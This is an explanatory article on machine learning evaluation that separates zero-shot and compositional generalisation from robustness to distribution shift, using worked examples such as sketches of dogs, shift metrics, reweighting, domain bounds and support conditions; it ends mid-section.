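# Zero-Shot Generalisation and Robustness to Distribution Shift as Separate Goals in Machine Learning Evaluation

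## What do zero-shot, composition and distribution shift mean?

Zero-shot generalisation and robustness to distribution shift are two goals in building and testing machine learning models. A model generalises zero-shot when it succeeds on a class, task or environment for which it had no training examples. Much of the work on this goal concerns compositional generalisation, which means performing correctly on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is tested or used on, and a model is robust when its performance stays high despite that difference.

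The two goals overlap, and a single test score can look like evidence for either. They are even harder to tell apart because different fields use "zero-shot" to mean different things, and "distribution shift" covers changes as different as a new camera and a new definition of the right answer.

### Training data, test data and support

In supervised learning, the training examples are inputs paired with correct answers, or labels, such as photos marked "cat" or "dog". A model can score perfectly on these by memorising them, so evaluators keep some examples back and score the model on this held-out test set. The usual assumption, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains, is that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. This distribution, written P(X, Y), assigns a probability to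 every possible pair of input X and answer Y.

When the assumption holds, the test data are in-distribution (ID), and the test score estimates how the model will do on more data of the same kind. It does not estimate how the model will do on data from a different distribution, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Kirk and colleagues also describe a second measure, the generalisation gap, which is the model's average error on the test data minus its average error on the training data. A small gap is normally a good sign, but a model that guesses at random on both datasets also has a gap of zero. The gap is also difficult to interpret when the test data come from a different distribution, because they may be easier or harder than the training data.

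Distributions can differ mildly or drastically, and comparing their supports helps to tell which. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Suppose 90% of the training photos show cats and 10% show dogs, while the test set is half and half. The distributions differ but their supports match, so the model has seen both kinds of animal in the test. If the training set has no dogs, the test photos of dogs fall outside the training support, and collecting more data from the same source will never add a dog. *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (Li, 2021) makes the general point that more training data does not necessarily help when test data lie outside the region that the training data cover, because the training distribution alone carries no information about how the test distribution will differ from it.

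The literal definition of support is of little use for images, since almost no photo repeats another pixel for pixel. In practice, evaluators describe support in terms of factors, which are the ways examples vary, such as object class, colour or image style. They then ask which values of each factor, and which combinations of values, have a probability above zero in training.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

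A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and answers in training and the one in testing. The joint distribution splits into parts in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(X | Y) is the probability of an input given the answer. Each of the three standard types of shift changes one factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) and keeps the other fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) both define them this way.

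- **Covariate shift** changes P(X) and leaves P(Y | X) alone. A spam filter that learned from one person's email moves to another person's inbox. The messages are different, but any given message would count as spam in both.
- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift, changes P(Y) and leaves P(X | Y) alone. During an epidemic a larger share of patients have influenza, while influenza produces the same symptoms as before.
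- **Concept shift**, or concept drift, changes P(Y | X) and leaves P(X) alone. Doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension, and patients with the same readings as last year now receive a different label.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, which concerns models that track what students know, calls concept drift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because it changes P(Y | X), the relationship that a supervised model tries to estimate. What the model learned is then out of date. Covariate shift leaves that relationship unchanged, though the model may have learned it badly for inputs it rarely saw in training.

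The types overlap more than their definitions suggest. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, recommends assuming label shift in medical diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, but adds that covariate and label shift can hold together when the input determines the label with certainty. The cat and dog photos above are an example. Raising the share of dogs from 10% to 50% changes the mix of both labels and images, but every clear photo of a dog keeps its label and dogs still look the same.

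A more serious difficulty arises when the training and test distributions have different supports. To check whether P(Y | X) has stayed the same, we compare the labels that the two distributions give for the same input, but this comparison is undefined if the input has zero probability in training. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) therefore calls existing definitions ill-defined under support mismatch. It instead uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions, to pair each training input with a test input, and then compares the labels within each pair. In most experimental work, researchers assume less formally, and usually with good reason, that people would have given the new inputs the same labels all along.

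### The senses of "zero-shot"

Before the term "zero-shot learning" was in use, *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) described an agent that receives a specification of a problem and must attempt it with very few examples or none. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) used the term for a classifier that must predict classes omitted from its training set.

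The classifier can do this because it receives a description of each missing class. Palatucci and colleagues split the work into two stages. The first maps an input to a list of properties, and researchers can train it on other classes. The second finds the class whose listed properties are closest to that list. In their illustration, five yes-or-no properties describe an animal: whether it is furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, is carnivorous and is slow-moving. A dog is then 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. If the first stage detects fur and a tail in a picture, the second has a good chance of returning "dog", even though the model was never trained on a picture of a dog.

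Their experiment applied this to brain scans. Nine people thought about 60 concrete nouns while a scanner recorded their neural activity. The researchers trained the model on 58 of the words, then had it choose which of the two remaining words matched a scan, and repeated this for every pair of held-out words. When the descriptions came from people's answers to 218 questions, such as whether the object is man-made, the model chose correctly 80.9% of the time on average. When they came from counts of which words occur near each other in text, its accuracy was 69.7%, against 50% for guessing. The held-out words were new to the model, but the participants and the scanning procedure were the same as in training.

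In computer vision, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, studied the same situation, in which the training and test classes do not overlap. They argued that this situation is the norm because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object.

In a second sense, the model is tested on new combinations of parts it saw in training. *From Red Wine to Red Tomato* (Misra, Gupta and Hebert, 2017) gives the example of a blue elephant, which people can recognise without ever having seen one. The paper uses MIT-States, a collection of images each labelled with one attribute and one object, from a total of 115 attributes and 245 objects. The model trained on 1,292 pairs and was tested on 700 others, whose attributes and objects had all appeared in training with other partners. Multiplying the scores of an attribute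 detector and an object detector ranked the right pair first for 9.8% of test images, compared with 0.14% by chance. Multiplication falls short because the same attribute can look different on different objects, as red does in wine and tomatoes. A method that learned how attributes and objects modify each other reached 13.1%.

Researchers now call this task compositional zero-shot learning. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) gives the example that most people who have seen fried chips and toasted bread could immediately recognise fried bread. *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Liu, Li and Niu, 2026) describes an unseen pair as one that has a description in words but no image that the model has observed. The task's name does not specify which pairs a test includes. *CAMS* (2025) distinguishes a traditional test, which contains only unseen pairs,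 from a closed-world test, which also includes pairs from training, and an open-world test, which allows every possible pairing of attribute and object and would have 28,175 pairs for the MIT-States vocabulary.

The meaning of "zero-shot" changed again with language models. These models learn by predicting text, and a user can then describe a task to them in words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper on the model GPT-2, reported zero-shot results for reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, set the usage that most people now follow. In a zero-shot prompt, the evaluator gives an instruction but withholds worked examples. A one-shot prompt includes one example, and a few-shot prompt typically includes 10 to 100.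 Brown and colleagues say these terms leave open whether the model learns the task when prompted or recognises a pattern from its training. A model may well translate a sentence "zero-shot" after reading many translations. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, extended the term to whole datasets that the model had not trained on.

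The remaining sense of zero-shot is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Kirk and colleagues count a test as zero-shot if the policy runs in environments it was not trained in, with no further training there and no data from them.

In all of these uses, the phrase names something that the evaluator withheld: a class, a pairing, a demonstration or further training. It doesn't specify how much the test data differ from the training data. Kirk and colleagues count as zero-shot both new environments from the training distribution, which are the counterpart of an ordinary held-out test set, and environments from a different distribution. Conversely, the shift is large when a classifier that learned dogs from sharp daylight photos is tested on blurred night-time ones, but nobody using the phrase in its 2009 sense would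 call the test zero-shot, because the class "dog" had plenty of training examples.

### Sketches of dogs

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ask whether a model trained on photos of cats, photos of dogs and sketches of cats can recognise sketches of dogs. This simple case shows where the two goals overlap.

Two factors vary here, object class and image style. Every value of each factor occurs in training, but one combination, sketches of dogs, does not. In the notation Li uses for compositional generalisation, P(dog) > 0 and P(sketch) > 0 in training, but P(dog, sketch) = 0. If we also remove the sketches of cats from training and keep the same test, P(sketch) falls to zero, and the test uses an image style that is absent from training.

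| Training data | Photos of cats | Photos of dogs | Sketches of cats | Sketches of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some sketches | in training | in training | in training | test only |
| No sketches | in training | in training | absent | test only |

Kempf and colleagues call a group of images with a common style a domain. Success in the first row is compositional generalisation, and success in the second is domain generalisation, which means performance on a domain entirely absent from training. The test images are identical in the two rows, so a reader has to know the training data to tell which ability a score reflects.

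The two factors also have different roles in the task. Object class is task-relevant because the model's answer must reflect it. Style is a nuisance factor because it should not change the answer, so a model that ignored style altogether would do very well on sketches of dogs. These roles depend on the question rather than the images. If the question were whether each picture is a photo or a drawing, style would be task-relevant and class would be the nuisance factor. In the blue elephant test, both factors are task-relevant because the answer has to name the colour and the animal, so a model that ignored colour would fail.

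Li argues that the choice of factors is partly subjective. People see a sphinx as a human face on a lion's body, but they divide a centaur at the waist. Li does not think the choice is arbitrary, because it depends on how human perception works. The choice also affects what counts as new. An evaluator who lists only class and style will describe a sketch of a dog as a new pairing of familiar values. If the dog sketches are all in charcoal and the cat sketches in training were all in ink, an evaluator who also lists drawing material will find a value that never occurred in training.

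The dog-sketch test is not zero-shot if the term means testing on an unseen class, since the model has seen dogs. It is zero-shot if the term means testing on an unseen combination and the training data included sketches of other things. Evaluators do better to state what the score is meant to show than to rely on the label. To show that the model can recombine what it knows, they need evidence that the training data contained the parts but not the combination. To show that its performance holds when conditions change, they need to compare its scores before and after the change.

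## Is an unseen combination just one kind of distribution shift?

Researchers usually treat an unseen combination as one kind of distribution shift. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, call compositional generalisation a specific type of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, and Li classifies it the same way. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, list it with input corruption and spurious correlation as an OOD problem, one they think researchers have neglected. In language research, *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) notes that several datasets frame composition as an OOD problem in which the training and test distributions differ in ways that a compositional strategy would handle trivially.

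Testing on a combination that had zero probability in training is a distribution shift, because any difference between the training and test distributions counts as one. But many tests use combinations that could have occurred in training and happened not to, and this argument does not cover them. Because the argument is about data, it also leaves open whether a good score on unseen combinations supports the same claim as a good score under other shifts.

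### The definition by disjoint supports

Camposampiero and colleagues give the view a formal version. They assume that a finite set of factors generates every observation, and that some of these factors are task-relevant. One rule turns all the factors, plus some noise, into the input. Another turns the task-relevant factors into the label. A test is compositional when

supp P_train(G) ∩ supp P_test(G) = ∅

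and both rules stay the same. Here G stands for the task-relevant factors taken together, and "supp" means support. No combination of task-relevant values in the test may have any probability in training. In their example, a model trains on yellow apples and green bananas and must then recognise a green apple. The fixed rules matter because they exclude concept shift: the apple must still look like an apple when it is green, and "apple" must still be the right answer.

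The condition, read literally, would also allow a test on purple apples when nothing in training was purple. The paper's informal description rules this out because it covers only unknown combinations of known concepts.

The same condition works for tasks as well as images. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), a model receives a list of operations and a string of symbols, and must apply the operations to the string in order. The test lists never occur in training, but the strings come from the same uniform distribution in both. Only the combination and order of operations shift, though a new list may compute the same function as one seen in training.

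Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, set a weaker condition than disjoint supports. They require only that the test include some combination missing from training, and that every value in the test have occurred in training. Their example is Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. They train on three of the four bird and background groups and test on all four, so the supports overlap. This overlap affects how to read a score, because if the four groups are equally common in the test, a model can score 75% while getting every item from the unseen group wrong.

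### Unseen by chance

*Generalization without systematicity* (2017) introduced SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump opposite left twice", which a neural network must translate into a sequence of actions. In the first experiment, networks trained on a random 80% of the commands did very well on the other 20%, a test the paper describes as zero-shot. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports 100% average accuracy on the same kind of split.

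Every test command was new to the networks, but *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) points out that the training and test commands did not differ systematically, since they were split at random. Another SCAN split does create a systematic difference. Its training commands contain "around" and "right" but never in combination, and its test commands all combine them.

More combinations go unseen by chance as the space of combinations grows. Suppose examples vary along ten independent factors, each with ten equally likely values. That makes 10 billion combinations, and a million training examples cover at most 0.01% of them. A new example from the same distribution then has at least a 99.99% chance of being an unseen combination, so an ordinary ID test set would consist almost entirely of unseen combinations without any distribution shift.

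In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) compared the two situations directly. Their datasets contain an image for every possible combination of factors such as shape, size and colour. They trained models on about 30% of the images and tested them on the rest, dividing the images in several ways. One split was random, while another, the composition split, kept a whole corner of the space of combinations out of training. The training set might include small hearts and large squares, for example, while the test set contained small squares and large hearts.

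The random split and the composition split both test only unseen combinations, but Schott and colleagues treat the first as their in-distribution (ID) baseline and the second as out-of-distribution (OOD). Scores were much lower on the composition split for photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger, but only slightly lower for generated images of celebrity faces. The training sets were about the same size, so neither the amount of data nor the fact that the combinations were unseen explains the drop. It probably occurs because the composition split removes many of each test item's close neighbours from the training set, while the random split leaves close neighbours in.

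*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) expresses the distinction in terms of support. If the training distribution gives every point a positive probability, further sampling can reveal any of them. If some points have zero probability, their labels never appear, and this can remain a problem even when the training distribution covers infinitely many other points. An unseen combination must involve a distribution shift only if it had zero probability in training.

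In practice, researchers can't inspect the distribution behind a dataset. Wang and colleagues found an example of this difficulty in DomainNet, which contains 345 classes of object in six styles. After a random 80:20 split, some pairs of class and style had no training images, because only two images of each pair existed and neither was assigned to the training set. Someone with only the training set couldn't tell whether those pairs were missing by chance or because a researcher had removed them on purpose.

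### Shifts without new combinations

A distribution can also shift without producing any new combination. Changing the mix of cats and dogs, as in the earlier example, adds no new kind of photo. Making the test photos darker on average doesn't either, as long as they stay within the brightness range the model saw for each class.

Waterbirds in its usual form is a well-known test of robustness to changed proportions, because all four of its groups are present in training. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest training group has 3,498 images and the smallest has 56. Researchers use the dataset to find out whether a model that does well overall also does well on the rare groups. Mahajan and colleagues turn it into a compositional test by deleting the water birds on land.

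Other shifts introduce new values of a factor. Schott and colleagues contrast their work with benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, which add noise or snow to the test images. If the training images contain no snow, recombining their familiar values will not produce it.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, offer a way to measure such differences. They consider nuisance features, such as the style of a picture when the task is to name the animal. For each value z of the feature, p(z) is its probability in training and q(z) its probability in testing. They then sort the values into two sets. The set S contains those that have zero probability in training or in testing, and the set T contains those that occur in both. For a feature with separate values, their two measures are:

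Diversity shift = ½ Σ_{z in S} |p(z) − q(z)|

Correlation shift = ½ Σ_{z in T} √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

Diversity shift adds up the probability of values outside the shared support. Correlation shift measures how much the label probabilities change for values inside it. The square root gives less weight to values that are rare in training or testing. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

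*DecAug* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) had already described the two shifts with examples. PACS contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and evaluators usually train on three styles and test on the fourth, which produces diversity shift. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits, a 5 is usually green and a 4 usually red during training, and the colours swap in the test. Both colours appear in training, but their correlation with the digits has changed, which is correlation shift. Ye and colleagues found that most algorithms designed for OOD generalisation beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of dataset, those dominated by diversity shift and those dominated by correlation shift.

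### Sketches of dogs, calculated

Suppose a model is trained to name the animal in a picture, so style is the nuisance feature. The training set has equal numbers of cat photos, dog photos and cat sketches. The test set adds dog sketches, with all four combinations equally common.

Photos make up 2/3 of the training data and sketches 1/3, while each makes up 1/2 of the test. Both styles occur in both distributions, so the set S is empty and diversity shift is 0. For correlation shift, we compare the labels within each style. Half of the photos show cats in training and in testing, so photos contribute nothing. Sketches are 100% cats in training and 50% cats in testing. The probability of "cat" changes by ½ and that of "dog" by ½, which makes 1 in total. Correlation shift is therefore

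½ × √(1/3 × 1/2) × 1 ≈ 0.20

Ye and colleagues assume that each class makes up the same share of the training data as of the test data. This example breaks that assumption, since cats are 2/3 of the training data and half of the test data. They suggest reweighting the data in such cases. Counting every dog photo in the training data twice balances the classes and raises correlation shift to about 0.28, while diversity shift stays at 0.

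By this measure nothing in the test is new, although the model has never seen a sketch of a dog. The result changes if we treat the combination of class and style as the feature. Sketches of dogs then have probability 0 in training and 1/4 in testing, so diversity shift is ½ × 1/4 = 0.125. Correlation shift is 0, because the combination determines the label. Ye and colleagues meant the formulas for features that do not determine the label, so this use goes beyond their purpose, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of feature.

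The table repeats the calculation for two other training sets, without reweighting and with the same four-cell test.

| Training data | Diversity shift, by style | Correlation shift, by style | Diversity shift, by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sketches of dogs, 33% each of the other cells | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| No sketches of dogs, equal shares of the other cells | 0 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Photos only, half cats and half dogs | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

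A compositional test can ask a model to classify sketches of dogs when its training data includes sketches and dogs but no sketches of dogs. If we consider only style, removing the last few sketches of dogs hardly changes the training data, and the test looks like an ordinary case of a misleading correlation. If we consider each combination of style and class, it looks like a milder version of the test with no sketches in training. We need both views to identify a compositional test, because every style and every class appears in training but the tested combination does not.

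Several formal definitions use this pair of conditions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call this situation combination shift in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*. *AnyGoal* (2026), which studies models that predict the effects of actions, likewise checks each factor separately before calling a combination new. It adds that accuracy on the training distribution does not determine what a model will do with new combinations, because two models that agree on every familiar case may disagree on new ones.

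Researchers who classify shifts without comparing training and test support in both directions put unseen combinations in different categories. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example in which the training set contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test set mixes these shapes and colours freely. Six of the nine pairings are new, but the paper classifies the example as spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues use the category "attribute generalisation" for attributes that are missing from training. Their formula requires an attribute to have zero probability given the class, so a sketch of a dog would qualify if training contained no sketches of dogs, even if it contained thousands of sketches of cats.

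### Which factors have to combine?

Definitions also differ over which factors count as parts of a combination. Camposampiero and colleagues count only task-relevant ones. In their example, a dataset shows coloured shapes in a room, and the model must report an object's size, shape and colour but not the colours of the floor and wall. A small blue cube is a compositional test item only if no small blue cube appeared in training. If some did, showing one in front of a red wall for the first time does not make the test compositional.

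Wang and colleagues combine a class with a domain, and the model does not have to report the domain. They arrange the combinations in a grid with a row for each domain and a column for each class. A test is compositional if individual cells have no training examples but every row and every column still has some.

If the task is only to name the animal, the sketches of dogs are therefore compositional under Wang and colleagues' definition but not under Camposampiero and colleagues', because animal class is the only task-relevant factor and dogs have appeared in training. If the model also had to name the style, the same images would meet both definitions.

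The disagreement matters because a model can pass the two kinds of test in different ways. Ignoring style is enough to make a model robust to a change of style, such as when it has to name a sketched dog, but the blue elephant test requires it to track both colour and animal. Zhang and colleagues describe this requirement using invariance, where the output stays the same when a factor changes, and equivariance, where the output changes with it. A model that reports two factors needs each answer to be equivariant to its own factor and invariant to the other.

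It can still be difficult to train a model to ignore a nuisance factor when cells are missing. In the three-cell training set, every sketch is a cat, so "sketch" perfectly predicts the label "cat". Some domain generalisation methods push a model to represent all domains alike. Here, they would have to make the representations of the sketches, which are all cats, resemble those of the photos, which are half dogs. This could blur the difference between the animals. Zhang and colleagues found that invariance-based methods often brought only marginal gains under combination shift.

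### One goal or two?

The case for separate goals is that the two scores are meant to support different claims. A compositional generalisation score is meant to show a capability, that the model can combine familiar parts in new ways, while a robustness score is meant to show that its performance is reliable when conditions change. Suppose a model names 345 kinds of object with 95% accuracy on familiar pairs of class and style, and 70% on unseen pairs. Guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, so the model can clearly handle many unseen pairs, but the 25-point drop makes it unreliable. A second model that scores 40% on both has stable performance but is wrong 60% of the time.

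High accuracy on unseen combinations may not show that a network has learned reusable parts. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, tested several neural networks on two tasks built from reusable rules. Standard networks failed the OOD tests, while one with a specially engineered structure scored almost perfectly on one of the tasks. Its internal features showed that it had relied on biases specific to that task and had not learned reusable parts. The researchers conclude that OOD benchmarks alone are insufficient for evaluating compositionality. This would matter less to someone who only needed the network to work on that task, because it was still accurate on the OOD test.

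Some researchers separate the problems on other grounds. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) lists "compositional" as a separate category between in-distribution and two grades of OOD. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) say that their task "differs conceptually from traditional distribution shift problems", because those problems change the probabilities of situations but keep the same support. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) draws a similar contrast with earlier theory. The disagreement is partly about words, since the last two papers use "distribution shift" in a narrower sense than "any difference".

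Duan and colleagues also make a more substantial argument, using the example of a self-driving car that has learned to avoid trees and to wait for pedestrians, but never to do both at once. If the two never occur together in its training environment, neither more exploration nor more data from that environment will help. This is sound, but it applies equally to a style or type of weather absent from training. The argument separates shifts within the training support from shifts outside it, and robustness can involve either.

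The argument for treating unseen combinations as a kind of distribution shift is that the same mathematics covers both. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) treat one factor as the label and the rest as nuisances, and assume that images arise from factors in the same way in training and testing. Every shift is then a change in how often combinations of factors occur, and an unseen combination is one whose frequency in training was zero. This approach suits the first two lines of the table, since it would be odd to study a cell with 1% of the data and an empty cell as unrelated problems. A common framework also lets researchers compare methods. Wiles and colleagues evaluated 19 of them on six datasets, training more than 85,000 models, and found that pretraining and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, often helped.

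In the same experiments, the best method varied with the dataset and the type of shift, which shows the limit of grouping all shifts under a single heading. Yang and colleagues similarly found that the 20 algorithms they tested on 12 datasets improved performance under some shifts but not others. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that because "OOD" is ambiguous, people may believe they have made general progress when it holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data and ask researchers to state which shifts their work covers.

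The common view is therefore right that a combination with zero probability in training creates a distribution shift when it appears in a test, but it is misleading about goals, because the ability to handle that combination is not simply a part of robustness. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language, avoids this confusion by classifying each study along separate axes. One axis records the type of generalisation that a test is meant to capture, and its six types include compositional and robustness generalisation. Another records the kind of shift between the datasets. Under this scheme, two evaluators could use the same sketches of dogs and report the same shift, even if one is testing whether the model can recombine what it learned in training and the other is testing whether it stays accurate when the style changes.

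## What has to be true for a model to succeed at each?

Guaranteeing performance on a new distribution requires an assumption about how that distribution relates to the training data. Many robustness methods assume that the test data contains familiar kinds of examples in new proportions, or that the model can safely ignore whatever has changed. Neither assumption is enough to predict how two familiar parts will behave when they first appear together, which requires some knowledge of how parts combine.

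### Reweighting the training data

Suppose the test contains the same kinds of input as the training data in different proportions, and each input keeps its label. Importance weighting corrects for the difference by counting some training examples more heavily than others. If p(x) is the probability of input x in training and q(x) its probability in testing, then

E_test[loss] = E_train[(q(x) / p(x)) × loss]

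Here E is an average over a distribution, and the loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. A learner can use the weighted average to estimate test performance or minimise it during training.

In the earlier cat and dog example, the training photos are 90% cats and the test photos are 50% cats. Each cat photo gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each dog photo a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the model misclassifies 2% of cats and 20% of dogs, its unweighted error is 3.8% and its weighted error is 11%, which is the error it would have on the balanced test.

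The weights grow as the training probability shrinks. If sketches of dogs make up 1% of the training data and a quarter of the test, each gets a weight of 25. In a training set of 1,000 images, about ten sketches would represent a quarter of the test, and a few odd ones could distort the estimate. If the training data contains no sketches of dogs, the ratio's denominator is zero and there is no example to weight. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, point out that a long line of work on distribution shift assumes that the test support lies inside the training support, an assumption that rules this case out.

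### A bound on the test error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limit how much worse a classifier can do after a shift, without needing the ratio of probabilities. Let H be the set of two-label classifiers that the learner could produce. For every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the classifier's error on the test distribution T, also called the target.
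- ε_S(h) is its error on the training distribution S, the source.
- d(S, T) measures how far apart the distributions are, as far as classifiers in H can tell. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the training inputs and some share of the test inputs. The largest gap between those shares, over all pairs in H, is ½ d(S, T). Researchers can estimate it without labels.
- λ is the smallest total error, training plus test, that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large when the labels have changed so much that no classifier suits both distributions.

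We can apply the bound to the earlier example, where the training set has three cells and lacks sketches of dogs, and the test has four equal cells. Suppose that some classifier in H gets everything right, so λ = 0, and that H includes two classifiers that disagree only about sketches of dogs. They disagree on none of the training data and 25% of the test, so ½ d(S, T) is 0.25. A model with no training errors therefore has a test error of at most 25%, which is the error it would have if it got every sketch of a dog wrong. If the test contains only sketches of dogs, the bound rises to 100%.

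The bound is correct in both cases, but it gives no information about the missing cell. A smaller H could reduce the distance, but ruling out the other classifiers would need justification. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* also objects that it is unclear which realistic distributions satisfy the constraints Ben-David and colleagues need to guarantee generalisation.

### Preparing for the worst case

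Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) doesn't require a forecast of the test distribution. The designer specifies a set 𝒬 of distributions that might occur, and the learner looks for the model whose worst result over that set is best:

min over h of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(h)] ]

In a common version, group DRO, 𝒬 contains every mixture of the training groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so training aims to reduce that group's loss. This suits a dataset like Waterbirds, whose usual training set has images of all four groups.

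If a group is missing from training, the learner can't calculate that group's loss, so the maximum covers only the remaining groups. Mahajan and colleagues measured the effect by removing one group at a time from training while keeping it in the test set. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy on its worst test group fell from 87.3% to an average of 42.3%, about the same as the 43.0% from ordinary training with a group missing. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it fell from 91.0% to 67.8%.

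A designer could put unseen inputs into 𝒬, but would have to specify which ones and how to label them, and the guarantee would then cover only those changes. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model (a list of anticipated changes) that natural distribution shift does not imply.

### Filling in the fourth cell

An example with numbers shows what kind of assumption would help with an unseen combination. Suppose the right answer depends on two factors, a and b, and training supplies three of the four cells:

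| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 5 |
| a₂ | 4 | ? |

Now assume that the factors' contributions add, so f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). The top row shows that moving from b₁ to b₂ adds 3, and the first column shows that moving from a₁ to a₂ adds 2, so the missing cell must be 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. The learner doesn't need to know u and v individually. It could set u(a₁) to 0 and v(b₁) to 2, or both to 1, and would still get 7.

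This reasoning fails if we add an interaction term, so that f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + w(a, b). The term w could be zero in the three training cells and take any value in the fourth. A model that predicts 7 for the fourth cell and one that predicts 100 could both fit the training data perfectly, and more examples from the same three cells would not distinguish them.

A learner can still predict the fourth cell when the parts interact, provided it knows the form of the interaction. If the contributions multiply, the fourth cell must be 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. With the same three numbers, the answer is therefore 7, 10 or undetermined, depending on what the learner may assume about how the parts combine.

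### Which combinations must training include?

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a theoretical paper on reasoning in language models, divides compositional generalisation into identifying reusable modules from the training data and recombining them correctly. Much of the theory concerns identification, specifically which combinations of modules a learner has to see before it can work out what each one does.

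At minimum, the training data must cover the same values as the test for each factor taken separately. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* calls this compositional support. The grid above meets this condition because every row and column contains a number.

Compositional support is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose each image contains two small shapes, called sprites, and one can cover part of the other. If the two always appear in nearly the same place, part of the rear sprite is never visible, and no model can learn what that part looks like. The paper therefore adds a condition called sufficient support. For every value of a component, the training examples that share that value must together reveal its full effect on the output. Here, each pixel of the rear sprite must be visible at least once.

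Under the main theorem, a model that matches the true process on the training data also matches it on all new combinations, if both conditions hold and the model uses the correct composition rule. To test this, the researchers trained networks to draw the two sprites from a list of their positions, shapes, sizes and colours. During training, one sprite stayed at or near a standard setting while the other varied. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations and −0.500 over the whole range. A network with the composition rule built in scored 0.957 and 0.951. When the training positions were so close together that part of the rear sprite was always hidden, this second network's score over the whole range fell to 0.589.

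The theorem does not cover a learner that must discover the composition rule, as it would in language, or one that receives images without the list of factor values. It also assumes an exact fit to the training distribution and gives no error bound for an approximate one. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since one network in the experiments generalised even though it could not satisfy the second condition.

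*Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) adds a further requirement for tasks that combine modules. The training tasks need connected support, which means that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest. Suppose training on the number grid contains only the 2 in the top left and a 7 in the bottom right. Every row and column has an example, so compositional support holds. Because the grid is additive, the other two cells must sum to 9, but they could be 5 and 4, or 3 and 6. Without a training cell that links a₁ to b₂ or a₂ to b₁, the learner can't tell how much of the difference between 2 and 7 comes from each factor.

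When the conditions hold, Schug and colleagues show that a learner can identify the modules, up to a linear transformation, without seeing an exponential number of combinations. The guarantee applies when both the true process and the learner are hypernetworks, which are networks that generate the weights of another network. It does not cover other architectures trained on connected data.

### Guarantees for classifiers and sequence models

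Mahajan and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to image classification. They assume that each attribute contributes an "energy" to an image x and that the energies add:

p(x | bird, background) ∝ exp(−E₁(x, bird) − E₂(x, background))

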